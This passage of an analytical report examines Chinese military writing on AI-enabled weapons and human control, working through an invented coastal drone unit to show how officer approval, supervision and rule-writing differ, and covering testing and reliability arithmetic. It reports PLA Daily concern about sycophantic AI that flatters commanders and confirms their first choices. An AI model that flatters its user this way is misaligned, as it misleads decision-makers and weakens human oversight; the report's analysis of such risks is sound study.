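At 02:00, 40 contacts appear about 20 km out. The fastest are doing 30 knots and will cross the 12 km line in just under nine minutes. Under central control, an officer would examine each contact. At 45 seconds per contact, three officers working at once would need ten minutes, so some of the fast boats could cross the line before anyone had looked at them.

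| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | The unit gets its rules, limits and coordination logic | The commander and officers |
| 02:00 | Software merges the sensor reports and clears 25 contacts as fishing boats and cargo ships | Software, by criteria the officers chose |
| 02:01 | Fifteen drones fly out to the remaining 15 contacts | The drones share them out among themselves |
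| 02:06 | Cameras find nine boats that match the enemy type with nobody visible, four with people aboard and two that are unclear | Software on each drone |
| 02:06 to 02:09 | The four boats with people go to the command post, and drones shadow the two unclear ones | The commander, one boat at a time |
| Just before 02:09 | The nine matching boats cross the line and a drone attacks each of them | Each drone, under the afternoon's rules |

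The scheme's advantage is that it left the commander four cases to judge instead of 40, with about 45 seconds for each, and directed human attention to the boats with people on them.

It is harder to say who decided to attack the other nine boats. In the afternoon, before any of them had appeared, the commander authorised attacks on boats of that kind. The drones picked out these nine at night, and nobody considered them individually.

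Suppose one of the nine is a fishing boat with a broken identification transmitter and a crew asleep below deck. Its hull resembles the enemy type on radar and camera, and nobody is visible. The drone follows every rule and kills the crew. The officers made the mistake that afternoon, when they treated "nobody visible" as equivalent to "nobody aboard". An officer looking at the picture might have noticed a net on the stern, but might also have missed it with 45 seconds to look and another picture waiting.

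### Three stages, and learning in wartime

Sheng, Liang and Song expect a force to reach this point in three stages, for which they give no dates. Each stage ends when a mismatch, which they call its main "contradiction", a Marxist term, pushes the force into the next.

In the first stage, enhancement, the force keeps its structure and adds AI to particular tasks. In our coastal unit, software would label the contacts, but an officer would still approve every attack. This stage is also meant to collect data, prove the technology and build trust between people and machines. That trust affects the later stages, because if officers overrule the software only twice in a thousand cases, their approval begins to look like a waste of time, even though one of those two decisions could have prevented an attack on a ferry. The stage ends when the old structure holds the new tools back, for example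 when contacts labelled in one second wait ten minutes for an officer's signature.

The second stage, restructuring, begins once AI has spread past a tipping point and become a requirement rather than an option. Headquarters lose layers, units from different domains form mixed groups, and parts of the force become partly autonomous. The coastal unit is at this stage on the night of the 40 contacts.

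In the third stage, autonomous evolution, the operational system senses, decides, coordinates and develops by itself. The authors describe this as a balance between autonomy and control, not simply the removal of people, and say that the more the algorithms dominate, the more people must constrain them with rules and supervise them. They also expect people to move from approving each step to watching, and perhaps eventually out of the loop, which is hard to reconcile with their call for more human control.

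The PLA seems to be near the beginning of intelligentization. In Guo's report, the Chinese military commentator Zhang Junshe says that the work has only just started.

Learning continues through all three stages. Sheng, Liang and Song argue that a force's ability can keep developing after its equipment arrives. They want data collection, algorithm updates and simulation checks built into its daily operations, with "offline evolution" in peacetime continuing without a break as "online evolution" during war. They believe the side that improves faster gains more the longer a war lasts.

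Wartime learning complicates control through rules. Suppose the enemy notices that our drones request permission when they detect people, and the next night sends 30 boats with mannequins in the seats. The commander now has 30 cases to review, which takes more than 22 minutes at 45 seconds each. A software update could solve this by classifying figures that never move as mannequins. The rule still requires a drone to request permission when there are people aboard, but the software would now classify a frightened man sitting very still as a mannequin, so the drone wouldn't request permission.

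The person who approves the update therefore has as much power over who gets killed as the person who wrote the rule. The article calls for stability tests before a system enters service and human review points in the chain of decisions, but it does not specify who would approve a change during a battle.

### When should a person take the lead?

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* divides the work according to the task. Its general design has two layers. The lower layer, for situational awareness, merges and analyses different kinds of data, such as images and sound. The upper layer makes the decision in one of three ways. People lead when the task is open-ended and very uncertain. Machines lead when there is less uncertainty and the procedure is fairly fixed, as in production scheduling. People and machines work as equals when their strengths complement each other.

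The review also claims that human-machine fusion systems cannot operate independently where safety is critical, because the mechanisms for trust are imperfect and ethical constraints remain. The review bases this judgment on other people's research and applies it unevenly. Its classification lists driverless cars, which are safety-critical, as a typical case in which the person is a bystander who cannot intervene. The claim is best read as an opinion about present technology that could change as the technology improves.

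The review contains little about what the PLA requires. All eight systems in its table of military examples, including the US Navy's Aegis combat system and Palantir's Gotham software, come from American or British developers. The review describes the whole field as still in its infancy.

Still, some of the studies it covers would worry the commander of our coastal unit. In one, on understanding military situations, people and machines worked together less efficiently when something happened suddenly. In another, on automated driving, handing control back to drivers failed more often when they were tired. The commander faces a sudden event at 02:06, with four decisions to make at once.

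The review's test of uncertainty also poses a problem for pre-written rules in wartime. Sorting boats by type looks like a task for machines to lead in peacetime, when fishing boats behave as expected. In war the enemy has reason to make its boats look harmless, so uncertainty rises just as the time to decide shrinks. By the review's criteria a person should then take the lead, but the need for speed that Sheng, Liang and Song describe favours leaving the decision to the drone.

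## Do Chinese military writers want a person to approve each use of force?

Most PLA writers want people to stay in command, but few say that a person should approve each attack. Many would keep people at headquarters and let machines do much of the fighting under loose control. The PLA Daily promises more and more often that the commander has the final decision. These positions are largely compatible, because a commander can have the final decision without looking at each target.

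### People in command, machines in the fight

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles gives the broadest view of the debate up to 2020. Most of the writers kept people in command at the strategic level and expected only limited human control over machines at the tactical level. Blockading a port is a strategic decision, while sinking a particular boat outside it is a tactical one, as are most decisions to fire. A writer who wants people in charge of the war may therefore still expect no one to approve the sinking.

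In Japan, a 2020 survey by 飯田 found much the same split. PLA writers expected AI and human commanders to make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. They also expected uncrewed systems to do most of the fighting, while people moved back from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. The two surveys cover the same few years of Chinese writing, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

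The writers in the American survey disagreed about how much tactical control people should keep, and a minority expected full autonomy. Li Minghai expressed this minority view in January 2019, claiming that neural networks would take people out of the loop.

The usual argument for loosening human control is speed. Writers in the survey expected AI to speed up the whole "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an American term for the cycle of combat decisions. A contributor to the PLA Daily wrote in May 2021 that this cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict of 2020, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The contributor concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look dull and slow.

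A drone with both a camera and a missile saves the minutes that one unit would spend reporting a target to another, even if an operator watches the video and fires. The figures therefore don't show that the person has to be removed from the decision to fire. The contributor also objected to relying on experience alone, which leaves room for a commander who has software to help.

A year earlier, in May 2020, another contributor to the PLA Daily had treated the same acceleration as a danger. The contributor warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics to strategic decisions. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began and quickly work out how to strike them. The other side would have less time to respond and so more reason to attack first. The contributor called this a prisoner's dilemma,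 in which states knowingly take risks because no great power dares to fall behind. If that is right, the PLA could end up with very little human supervision without any of its officers wanting it.

### Is "on the loop" the destination?

By 2022 some writers were treating human approval of each action as a temporary phase. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised a PLA Daily article, "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems", which described human in the loop as an intermediate stage where computers take over part of command and people and machines interact a great deal. In this account, as the software becomes more reliable, people trust it more and stop controlling weapons directly, but commanders can still step in to change an operation's direction, targets or speed.

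This forecast depends on officers' trust growing because the machines are reliable. Officers can also come to trust a machine because it has not yet faced a situation it can't handle. The contributors did set one practical condition, that command systems present information in a form people can easily take in. They expected three-dimensional displays, voice commands and eventually brain-machine interfaces to help.

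A researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy put more weight on people, in an article that CNA summarised in the same issue. People would plan the mission, decide when and how to use unmanned systems, and evaluate the results. They would also write the algorithms that keep the machines within the laws of war, and they must be able to monitor the machines and intervene. Although the article's title calls for attention to the role of humans, that role amounts to supervision on the loop during the fighting. The researcher wanted people to redirect unmanned systems as the battle changes because the systems could not yet do this well enough themselves, so this part of the human role may be temporary.

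Much of this debate concerned machines more capable than those the PLA had. In April 2023 a contributor to the PLA Daily wrote that an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle working with a crewed one should hold its place in the formation, avoid threats by itself and carry out its crewed partner's orders "relatively autonomously", within the limits set for the task. The contributor added that existing uncrewed platforms were not very intelligent and had little autonomy.

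### Articles that insist on the human role

*People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, ran a series to explain intelligentized warfare to naval personnel, and the US Naval War College translated two of the articles. In one, *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) opposed both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. Zhang argued that AI can disrupt the form of war but cannot change war's political nature, and that the officers, soldiers and ordinary people who take part still determine the outcome.

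The statement that people determine the outcome of wars does not settle whether a person must control a particular weapon. Zhang also expected weapon systems with a weak centre, or none, to become the trend and to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model".

The other translated article, Zhao and Su (2024) in *Dominating the Battlefield*, covers the advantages of unmanned intelligent forces. Christopher Sharman, who directs the Naval War College institute that published both translations, wrote that the article highlights how such systems add flexibility by removing the need for command and control. Zhang's caution and this enthusiasm thus appeared in the same series, in the same official publication.

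A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 defended the commander's role more strongly than Zhang did. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a *South China Morning Post* report, the PLA Daily preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", and one in which machines analyse data and suggest actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders".

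The report presents two different arrangements together. In one, the machine acts on a human plan, so it may choose the particular boat. In the other, the machine only advises and a person chooses. The article's example is missile defence, where even advanced autonomous systems "typically" rely on human operators for the final decision. The word "typically" leaves open what happens in the hardest case, when a salvo arrives faster than an operator can judge it.

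### How often does the newspaper make the promise?

Lim measured how common such assurances are, as part of a larger argument that Xi has been purging the commanders PLA Daily calls irreplaceable. He collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched the full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

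| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The assurances grew faster than the coverage of AI, so enthusiasm for the technology has not displaced them. The increase in their share is modest, though, and may reflect a change in the newspaper's topics. Lim also found that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and an article on command is much more likely to mention the commander's authority than one on aircraft maintenance software. Relative to the command articles, the assurances became only slightly more frequent, and because the tripling is approximate, they may not have become more frequent at all.

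Human authority may have been irrelevant to most of the other 94 per cent of AI articles, so the low share doesn't mean that their writers oppose it. A keyword search also can't distinguish an article devoted to human control from one that adds a reassuring sentence at the end. The phrase "human-in-the-loop" is especially hard to interpret, because a writer may use it, as the contributors did in 2022, for a stage that armies will leave behind.

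Lim reads the counts as evidence of the institution's commitment, not its sincerity, and doesn't claim to know what officers privately believe. It is harder to establish what the institution is committed to. He notes that when the newspaper discusses autonomy, it describes commanders delegating limited freedom to machines and keeping the authority to intervene. Such an article might well count as an affirmation, even though a weapon it describes could fire without anyone's approval.

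### The reasons for keeping people

Lim found that the central reason given in these articles is responsibility. A PLA Daily contributor wrote in 2025 that AI cannot settle how command authority and responsibility are allocated, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Under this principle, someone must answer for an attack, but that person need not have approved it. In the invented coastal unit, the commander who wrote the afternoon's rules could face a court over the dead fishermen without having seen their boat. The principle doesn't determine whether a court should hold the commander to account for a mistake in the software.

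The December 2024 article also cites human creativity. According to The Star, it argues that human commanders respond to events as they happen and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, whereas AI stays within its algorithms and seldom produces anything original. Creativity is a good reason to have people make the plan, but not to have them check the nine boats, which is a dull task with no room for invention. Not everyone in the PLA accepts the argument. In a China Military Online article described by CNA, three researchers from PLA unit 61001 expected AI to give commanders of average intelligence the genius of history's greatest commanders.

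Protection against error, another reason given in the same December article, best justifies having an officer look at a picture before each shot. Because AI is a "black box", whose users cannot see how it reached an answer, a person should make the final decision and catch its mistakes. That only works if the person looks at the particular case, with enough time and information to disagree.

The argument that people, not things, are the main factor deciding victory in war is long-standing in Marxist and Maoist thought. A PLA Daily contributor restated it in March 2023 in an article on people's war, the Maoist strategy of relying on the population and mobilising it. The statement appears in a passage on the support of the masses. In June 2022 CNA noted an article reporting Xi's view that humans, not machines, are the decisive factor. A general could believe this and still send out unsupervised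 drones, since people would have designed and built them and chosen the war's aims.

Although the PLA belongs to a political party, the PLA Daily rarely cites party command as a reason for requiring human approval. Lim calls the newspaper's justification "strikingly professional rather than political". Party command could favour either human approval or automation. A leadership that wants control over every shot may insist on human approval up the chain, but one that distrusts its officers may prefer software that follows the rules it has approved.

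### What "final authority" can mean

The PLA Daily article of November 2026 on micro-decision centres contains the clearest statement of what role people might eventually have. Sheng, Liang and Song write that people move from giving approval at each level, in the loop, to supervising and intervening, on the loop. This "may eventually" (最终可能) give way to machines adapting quickly with people out of the loop. In the next sentence, they write that people change from operators into rule designers and "final arbiters" (最终裁决者).

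The writers present the last step as a possibility and don't recommend that the PLA take it. They also want to make clear that humans have ultimate control over military AI, in a paragraph on arms races and the need for international rules. But if nobody is watching in time to intervene, it is hard to see what the final arbiter would decide. The arbiter could have settled the matter in the rules beforehand, or could decide afterwards whether to change those rules or end the operation, but neither would help the boat under attack.

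Their proposals for managing risk suggest another possibility, in which the system automatically switches to error-prevention and passes the case to a person when its confidence in its answer is low. With the coastal unit, this would not have saved the sleeping fishermen, because their boat clearly matched the enemy type.

The same words, "the commander has final authority", could describe any of four arrangements in that unit.

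| The commander's authority | What happens to the nine matching boats |
|---|---|
| Approves each strike | An officer examines each boat, and no drone attacks without permission |
| Can stop a strike | The drones attack unless an officer notices a mistake and cancels in time |
| Decides doubtful cases | An officer sees only boats the software is unsure about, and the drones attack the rest |
| Writes the rules | The drones attack under the afternoon's rules, with no officer involved |

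The human-on-the-loop article of 2022 and the naval researcher's article describe a human with the power to stop a strike. Sheng, Liang and Song combine human review of doubtful cases with control through rules, and in the last stage they think might come, mainly the rules would remain. The December 2024 article can be read as supporting approval of each strike, especially in its remarks on errors and missile defence, but its model, in which humans plan and machines execute, also fits a commander who only writes the rules. A statement that humans will keep the final decision is consistent with any of these four forms of control.

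In January 2025, three weeks after the article on human planning, Rong and Hu came closer to asking this question directly. Discussing artificial general intelligence, they asked whether people can give it the authority to fire. Without that authority, they wrote, its deterrent effect will be much smaller, but they also asked whether people can leave human life and death to machines that have no connection to either. They called for keeping AI under human control, which leaves open whether a person must approve each shot. Their remark about deterrence suggests why a military might avoid promising such approval in public. An enemy that knows an officer must approve every shot can plan to send more targets than the officers can examine.

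## Why do critics say that this framing puts human supervision second?

If an enemy can send more targets than officers can examine, a military has a reason to stop consulting them. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kania (2020) warned that operational expediency could "supersede safety if having a human in the loop became a liability". She was describing a possible future, and in the near term she expected the PLA to keep people in the loop, or at least on it, because the technology could not yet work without them. She also found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to remove people from decisions.

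Other writers make parts of a broader criticism. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission, linked AI to systems confrontation. He argued that the PLA must process information "at a speed only computers can match" to find and hit the weak points of an American force during a war. He did not accuse the PLA of neglecting human supervision. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn of weapons that an operator cannot override in time, but their warning applies to military AI in any country.

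The strong version of the criticism holds that thinking in systems of systems itself pushes human supervision into second place. Assembled from several writers, it runs as follows:

1. The PLA judges a force by the speed and resilience of its network.
2. A person who must approve each attack slows the network down.
3. Control therefore moves from the moment of attack to rules that officers write beforehand.
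4. The person left to watch has too little time or information to correct the machines.
5. When something goes wrong, responsibility spreads among rule-writers, programmers and commanders until nobody really carries it.

### Does approval only slow the network down?

Chinese writers prize speed and resilience. A PLA Daily article of 3 November 2026 opened by calling the way AI adds to combat power the key to releasing combat effectiveness and gaining an advantage, but any army's newspaper might print that. The criticism holds only if the PLA also leaves human checking out of its idea of effectiveness, and it has no obvious reason to do so. A network that wasted a drone on a ferry or sank one of the PLA's own patrol boats would be less effective. Kania thought the PLA was fairly pragmatic about the safety and reliability of new technology.

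A staff can time every approval in an exercise, but the results can show that an officer saved a ferry only if the exercise included one. A headquarters that judges the whole network will therefore tend to see the delay that supervision causes more clearly than the harm it prevents. This part of the criticism does come from the system-of-systems idea, and it is fair.

Critics can also cite the PLA's 2011 dictionary, which Kania quotes. It defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The definition does not mention an officer's approval, but it describes a kind of weapon, not a unit's orders for using it.

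Human approval causes a delay only when the next step has to wait for it. The drones in the invented coastal unit need about five minutes to reach the boats, so an officer can study radar tracks during that time without delaying the unit. There is no such spare time when a missile is incoming, though there may be hours in a blockade.

The Party has its own reasons to want a person in the loop. Chinese leaders have long preferred central control of the armed forces, and Kania thought they might be unwilling to hand it to individual officers, let alone machines, for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". For nuclear weapons, she considered it all but certain that Xi would stay in the loop. But party control can also favour automation, and Stokes left open whether it would encourage or limit it. He wrote that commanders may distrust opaque software, while leaders may trust programmable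 machines more than people. The latter possibility fits the claim that the PLA wants AI to make up for weak officers.

### Can strict rules replace a person?

In a Chinese text, Sheng, Liang and Song openly propose moving from approvals to advance rules. But such rules can be strict, and one could even require an officer's permission for every drone attack. The coastal commander could have required that a boat ignore two radio warnings before a drone attacked it, or could have allowed three attacks instead of ten. Either limit would have let boats carrying explosives come closer while the drones waited. The warning rule also might not have protected the fishermen asleep below deck, because they would not have responded to the radio.

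Some Western authors defend the same move. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), written at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, objects to "meaningful human control", a common standard for responsible use of autonomous weapons. It argues that the standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command.

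Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command in four parts: intent, roles and responsibilities, rules and constraints, and monitoring of progress. Sheng, Liang and Song's rules overlap with some of these, so exercising control earlier is not unique to China. But Hepworth and colleagues are cautious about machines, and mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for a machine, depending on the context.

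Sheng, Liang and Song also propose that the system refer doubtful cases to a person, but how much this protects anyone depends on where the designers set the confidence threshold. If the coastal drones refer a boat to an officer whenever their confidence falls below 95 per cent, they might refer two boats in a night. At a threshold of 99 per cent they might refer nine, and the officers would again have to review most of the night's targets. A worse problem is that the software may still report 99 per cent confidence when it is performing badly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how the performance of AI can drop sharply outside the conditions it was trained on, sometimes because of a change that a person would consider irrelevant.

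Even if the rules are strict, the party can relax them in a crisis without telling anyone, because China has no independent court or legislature that could hold the PLA to them. China's public position also leaves room for looser rules. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American use of military AI and called for people to take the lead in the field. He added that all related weapons must remain under human control, according to the Thai news site MGR Online. A commander who sets the rules in advance and then leaves the weapons unsupervised could claim to meet that standard. China also has a narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban.

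### Forty boats and one officer

Whether the person watching has enough time depends partly on how many targets there are and how fast they move. If all 40 contacts off the coast are fast attack boats and one officer has to approve every attack, the approvals take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. The boats need eight minutes and 38 seconds to get from 20 km out to the 12 km line, and by then the officer has finished with 17 of them.

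If one approval takes *t* seconds, *k* officers can deal with *kT/t* boats in *T* seconds. The camera pictures arrive only at 02:06, which leaves each officer time for five boats before the line, or 15 among three officers. Adding two officers would seem to solve the problem only if all three could start when the boats first appear, in which case they could handle 51.

Fifteen is too few for an attack by 40 boats, but it was enough on the night of the original example, when only nine boats matched the enemy type. Three officers could have looked at three each in a minute and a half while the commander dealt with the four boats that had people aboard. The drones attacked on their own because the afternoon's rules allowed it, not because the unit lacked people. A better rule might have let the drones attack without approval only when there were more than 15 boats, though an enemy who learned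 of the rule would send 16 to exceed the limit.

An officer on the loop has much less time. Suppose the drones attack unless someone cancels within ten seconds, and all 40 countdowns start together. One officer then has a quarter of a second for each attack. That is roughly how long a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, so there is no time to look at the picture.

| Who checks | 40 boats at once | Nine boats at once |
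|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each attack | 20 minutes in all | 4.5 minutes in all |
| Three officers share the approvals | 7 minutes in all | 1.5 minutes in all |
| One officer can cancel within ten seconds | 0.25 seconds a boat | 1.1 seconds a boat |
| Three officers can cancel within ten seconds | 0.75 seconds a boat | 3.3 seconds a boat |

The officer could have one button that cancels every strike, and ten seconds is long enough to press it. But pressing it would save the fishermen and let every attack boat through, so few officers would do it on a suspicion. The drones could also attack one after another, but at 30-second intervals the last dozen or more boats would reach the shore before a drone attacked them.

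The same arithmetic applies without a network, for example to the crew of a single ship's gun that fires in two seconds. The officer fails, as an American officer would, because there are too many targets and too little time for each.

### The officer who agrees with the screen

Extra time helps only if the officer is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, contrasts the idea of a human safeguard with "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to a tool. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list overtrust as one reason a military may not notice that a system has failed, giving the example of commanders who defer to faulty planning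 advice.

Invented figures can illustrate how this could affect the coastal unit. Its software wrongly marks ten boats in every 1,000 as hostile. A new officer checks carefully and catches five of these errors. After a year in which the software has been right 99 times out of 100, the same officer checks less carefully and catches one. The unit still has a human in the loop and its rules haven't changed, but drones now attack nine innocent boats instead of five.

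The check is weaker still when the officer and the software depend on the same evidence. If the camera shows nobody on deck, neither the software nor the officer will see anyone there. Software may also have chosen which evidence the officer sees. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an argument by Elise Annett and James Giordano that AI systems in American military networks determine which data are valuable before they present a commander with options.

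The Pentagon's adoption of language models has raised the same worry. According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), research suggests that such tools can undermine human thought and communication, and the debate about lethal autonomy obscures this danger. Keeping a person in the loop may add very little in any country.

In June 2026, the PLA Daily warned of a related problem, AI that flatters its user. Liu reports that the newspaper traced this sycophancy to training methods and human feedback, and expected "information cocoons" in which software confirms a commander's first choice and ignores the alternatives. AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, a fuller account in Italian, adds that the newspaper feared people would check the output less. It compared the effect to a "soft death" weapon that quietly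 wears down a commander's independent judgment.

So the PLA Daily has published a worry close to the critics' own, though it mainly concerns the generative models that help a staff to plan, not the image software in a drone. If the coastal unit's commander asked such a model in the afternoon whether "nobody visible" was a safe test for "nobody aboard", and received a yes, the fatal mistake would go into the rules with the model's output as apparent support.

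The newspaper wanted developers to test models for factual reliability under pressure before the PLA uses them. It said any system that advises on command should show its main assumptions, the evidence against them and the alternatives. It also wanted the PLA to adopt, as standard procedure, checks by several models, wargames against an opponent and human oversight. These remedies suit a headquarters that has hours to decide, but an officer with 30 seconds has no time to read the opposing evidence. Human oversight is also a doubtful remedy for a problem that weakens it, unless the overseers have time and some protection when they disagree.

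The worry extends beyond China. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines sycophantic military AI. The Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where Kwik works, notes that the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot for wartime use, and says he proposes better design and better training as remedies.

Political conditions in China may still make the problem worse. Lim argues that officers frightened by Xi's purges have reason to report what the leadership wants to hear, and that these reports then feed the software that advises commanders. He thinks targeting software that works mainly from sensors is much less exposed. He found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discuss AI and data integrity, but none that linked the purges to bad data for military AI. This may be only because no one could publish such a claim.

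### Who answers for the fishermen?

Several people could blame one another for the deaths of the fishing boat's crew: the commander who wrote the rule, the programmer who trained the software that matched the hull, whoever accepted that software for service, and the radar crew who passed on the track. Wu and Qiao complained of this problem in the PLA Daily in 2020, and researchers on the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff have since taken it up. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes a journal article in which they ask whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for civilian deaths and war crimes. They also write of a "trust crisis", because people cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions. Colville cautions that the PLA may have let the article appear as a signal to foreigners, or to mislead them.

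A military can answer the researchers' question by making a rule. The PLA could do this by adopting the PLA Daily's position that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, distinguishes the responsibility, authority and accountability a commander has from the decision-making a commander does. Under that distinction, a commander could hand over the decision to attack each boat and still take the blame for every attack.

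Naming the responsible person in advance keeps responsibility from being spread among many people. It may be unfair to a commander who could not have known about a software flaw, and it has no force without lawyers and investigators. In 2020 Kania found that the PLA had no legal career path comparable to that of American military lawyers. Some officers with legal training wanted more legal advice in the chain of command, and the Academy of Military Sciences had held a conference on the law of military AI in September 2019.

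Here the system of systems does add to the difficulty. When one unit detects a boat, another identifies it, and a third attacks it, more people contribute to each death than when one crew does all three. An American network would divide the work in the same way.

### What jamming changes, and what the theory adds

At 02:05 an enemy jammer cuts the link between the coastal drones and the command post, so no officer can approve or cancel anything the drones do. They can fly home, circle until the link returns, or attack under the afternoon's rules, and the commander must have chosen one of these beforehand. If they fly home, the enemy has put the unit out of action by jamming alone. Every military that uses drones faces this choice. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in war.

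Jamming, speed and numbers would therefore push the PLA towards autonomy even if no Chinese officer had written about *tixi*. A PLA Daily article of October 2026 opens with a remark by Engels that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, and often against the commander's will. If Engels was right, the theory of intelligentized warfare is more a response to the machines than a cause of their adoption.

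The theory still affects what the PLA might require of its machines. A force that plans to cut the enemy's links has to expect the enemy to do the same, so it must treat losing its own links as a normal part of war. This gives the PLA a reason besides speed to want autonomy, but it doesn't justify leaving officers out when the link works and there is time to look, as there was with the nine boats.

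## Does the PLA test AI-enabled weapons for safety?

A drone that has lost its communications link can't receive orders from an officer, so its behaviour depends on its rules, its software and which faults were fixed in testing before it flew. Critics who think the PLA puts the network's performance ahead of human supervision often say it also puts performance ahead of safety testing. "Test and evaluation" is the military term for the trials and analysis used to decide whether a system works, and whether it fails safely, before and after it enters service. A system of systems is hard for any military to test, and a calculation with invented figures shows why.

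### Fifty parts and 1,225 pairs

The imaginary coastal unit might have 50 components: 40 drones, two radars, the ship-identification receiver, and seven programs that merge, sort and pass on the data. Checking every component separately takes 50 tests. But two components that each pass may still fail together, and 50 components make 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Testing one pair a day would take more than three years. It would still miss faults that appear only when three particular components interact, and there are 19,600 possible groups of three.

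A radar whose clock is two seconds slow might pass its own test, and so might the drone that flies to the positions the radar reports. But if they were used together against a boat doing 30 knots, the radar would send the drone to a point about 30 metres from the boat. In open water the drone's camera would still find the boat, but in a crowded channel it might find a different one.

Testers can skip many of the pairs, because not every component exchanges data with every other. If 49 components report only to the fiftieth, there are 49 links to test. PLA authors want more links than that so that the network can survive the loss of a node, and each extra link adds to the testing.

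Reliability also falls as parts are added. If a system needs all 50 of its components to work, and each independently works 99 per cent of the time, the system works only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99 to the 50th power).

Spares change the result a good deal. The coastal unit could work with just 30 of its drones and one radar, so drone and radar failures will almost never stop it. The receiver and the seven programs have no spares, so the unit works only when all eight do, which is about 92 per cent of the time.

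The result also depends on the assumption that components fail independently. The system would work 99 per cent of the time, even without spares, if all 50 components failed in the same hours, such as during thick fog, but only half the time if no two ever failed at once. Shared faults therefore raise the calculated reliability, but they make spares useless. All 40 drones carry the same image software, and if it mistakes a certain fishing boat for an attack boat, a second drone sent to check will repeat the mistake.

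A weapon can attack the wrong boat without malfunctioning, so a reliable weapon is not necessarily safe. Suppose two programs examine every boat, and each wrongly marks 1 per cent of fishing boats as hostile. If their errors are independent, nearly 2 per cent of fishing boats are in danger when either program can trigger an attack, but only one in 10,000 when both must agree. If developers trained both programs on the same photographs, the two may make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 1 per cent even when both must agree. Requiring agreement also lets more real attack boats through, so a commander who worries mainly about resilience may let either program trigger an attack, despite the greater danger to fishing boats.

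### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers sail a fishing boat past the drones 300 times and no drone attacks it. The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because drones that wrongly attack 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. If the unit meets 2,000 fishing boats in a season, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 20 attacks on fishermen. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

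Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble war. If the testers ran 30 trials on each of ten nights, and errors depend entirely on the night's light and sea, they have tested only ten independent cases. Ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent. If every boat in the trials had somebody on deck, the results don't cover a boat whose crew is asleep below.

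The test record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In their November 2026 article, Sheng, Liang and Song argue that a force's algorithms should keep changing during a war. If an update teaches the drones to ignore mannequins, earlier trials with people aboard become poor evidence of how the drones will behave. Repeating 300 trials after every nightly update would take 9,000 trials a month. Engineers could instead replay video from the old trials to the updated software to check whether the update has broken something that used to work, but the recordings can't include tricks the enemy has invented since. Kania noted that an enemy could also manipulate the learning itself.

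### A warning from 2020

In April 2020 Kania warned that the PLA, in its pursuit of a technological advantage, "could rush to deploy weapons systems that are unsafe, untested, or unreliable". Her main reason was the pressure on the PLA to catch up with American forces. She added that complex systems are more prone to accidents, especially when an enemy interferes with them, and that the PLA has no recent experience of war. Realistic training and good simulations can only partly make up for that inexperience. At the time, the PLA had released no public policy or official statement describing how it tested weapons.

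She also gave reasons to think the worst might not happen. The PLA had experience testing weapons at several dedicated bases, and a few Chinese military scientists were starting to pay more attention to the risks of autonomous weapons. Her paper mentions crashes of Chinese armed drones, but well-tested aircraft can crash too, and it mentions no AI weapon that the PLA had put into service untested. She was warning about what might happen, and the PLA has since issued new rules.

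People who repeat the warning today may mean that Chinese writers ignore testing, that the PLA tests weapons badly, or that outsiders can't see what testing it does. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is the easiest to check.

### Do Chinese writers ignore testing?

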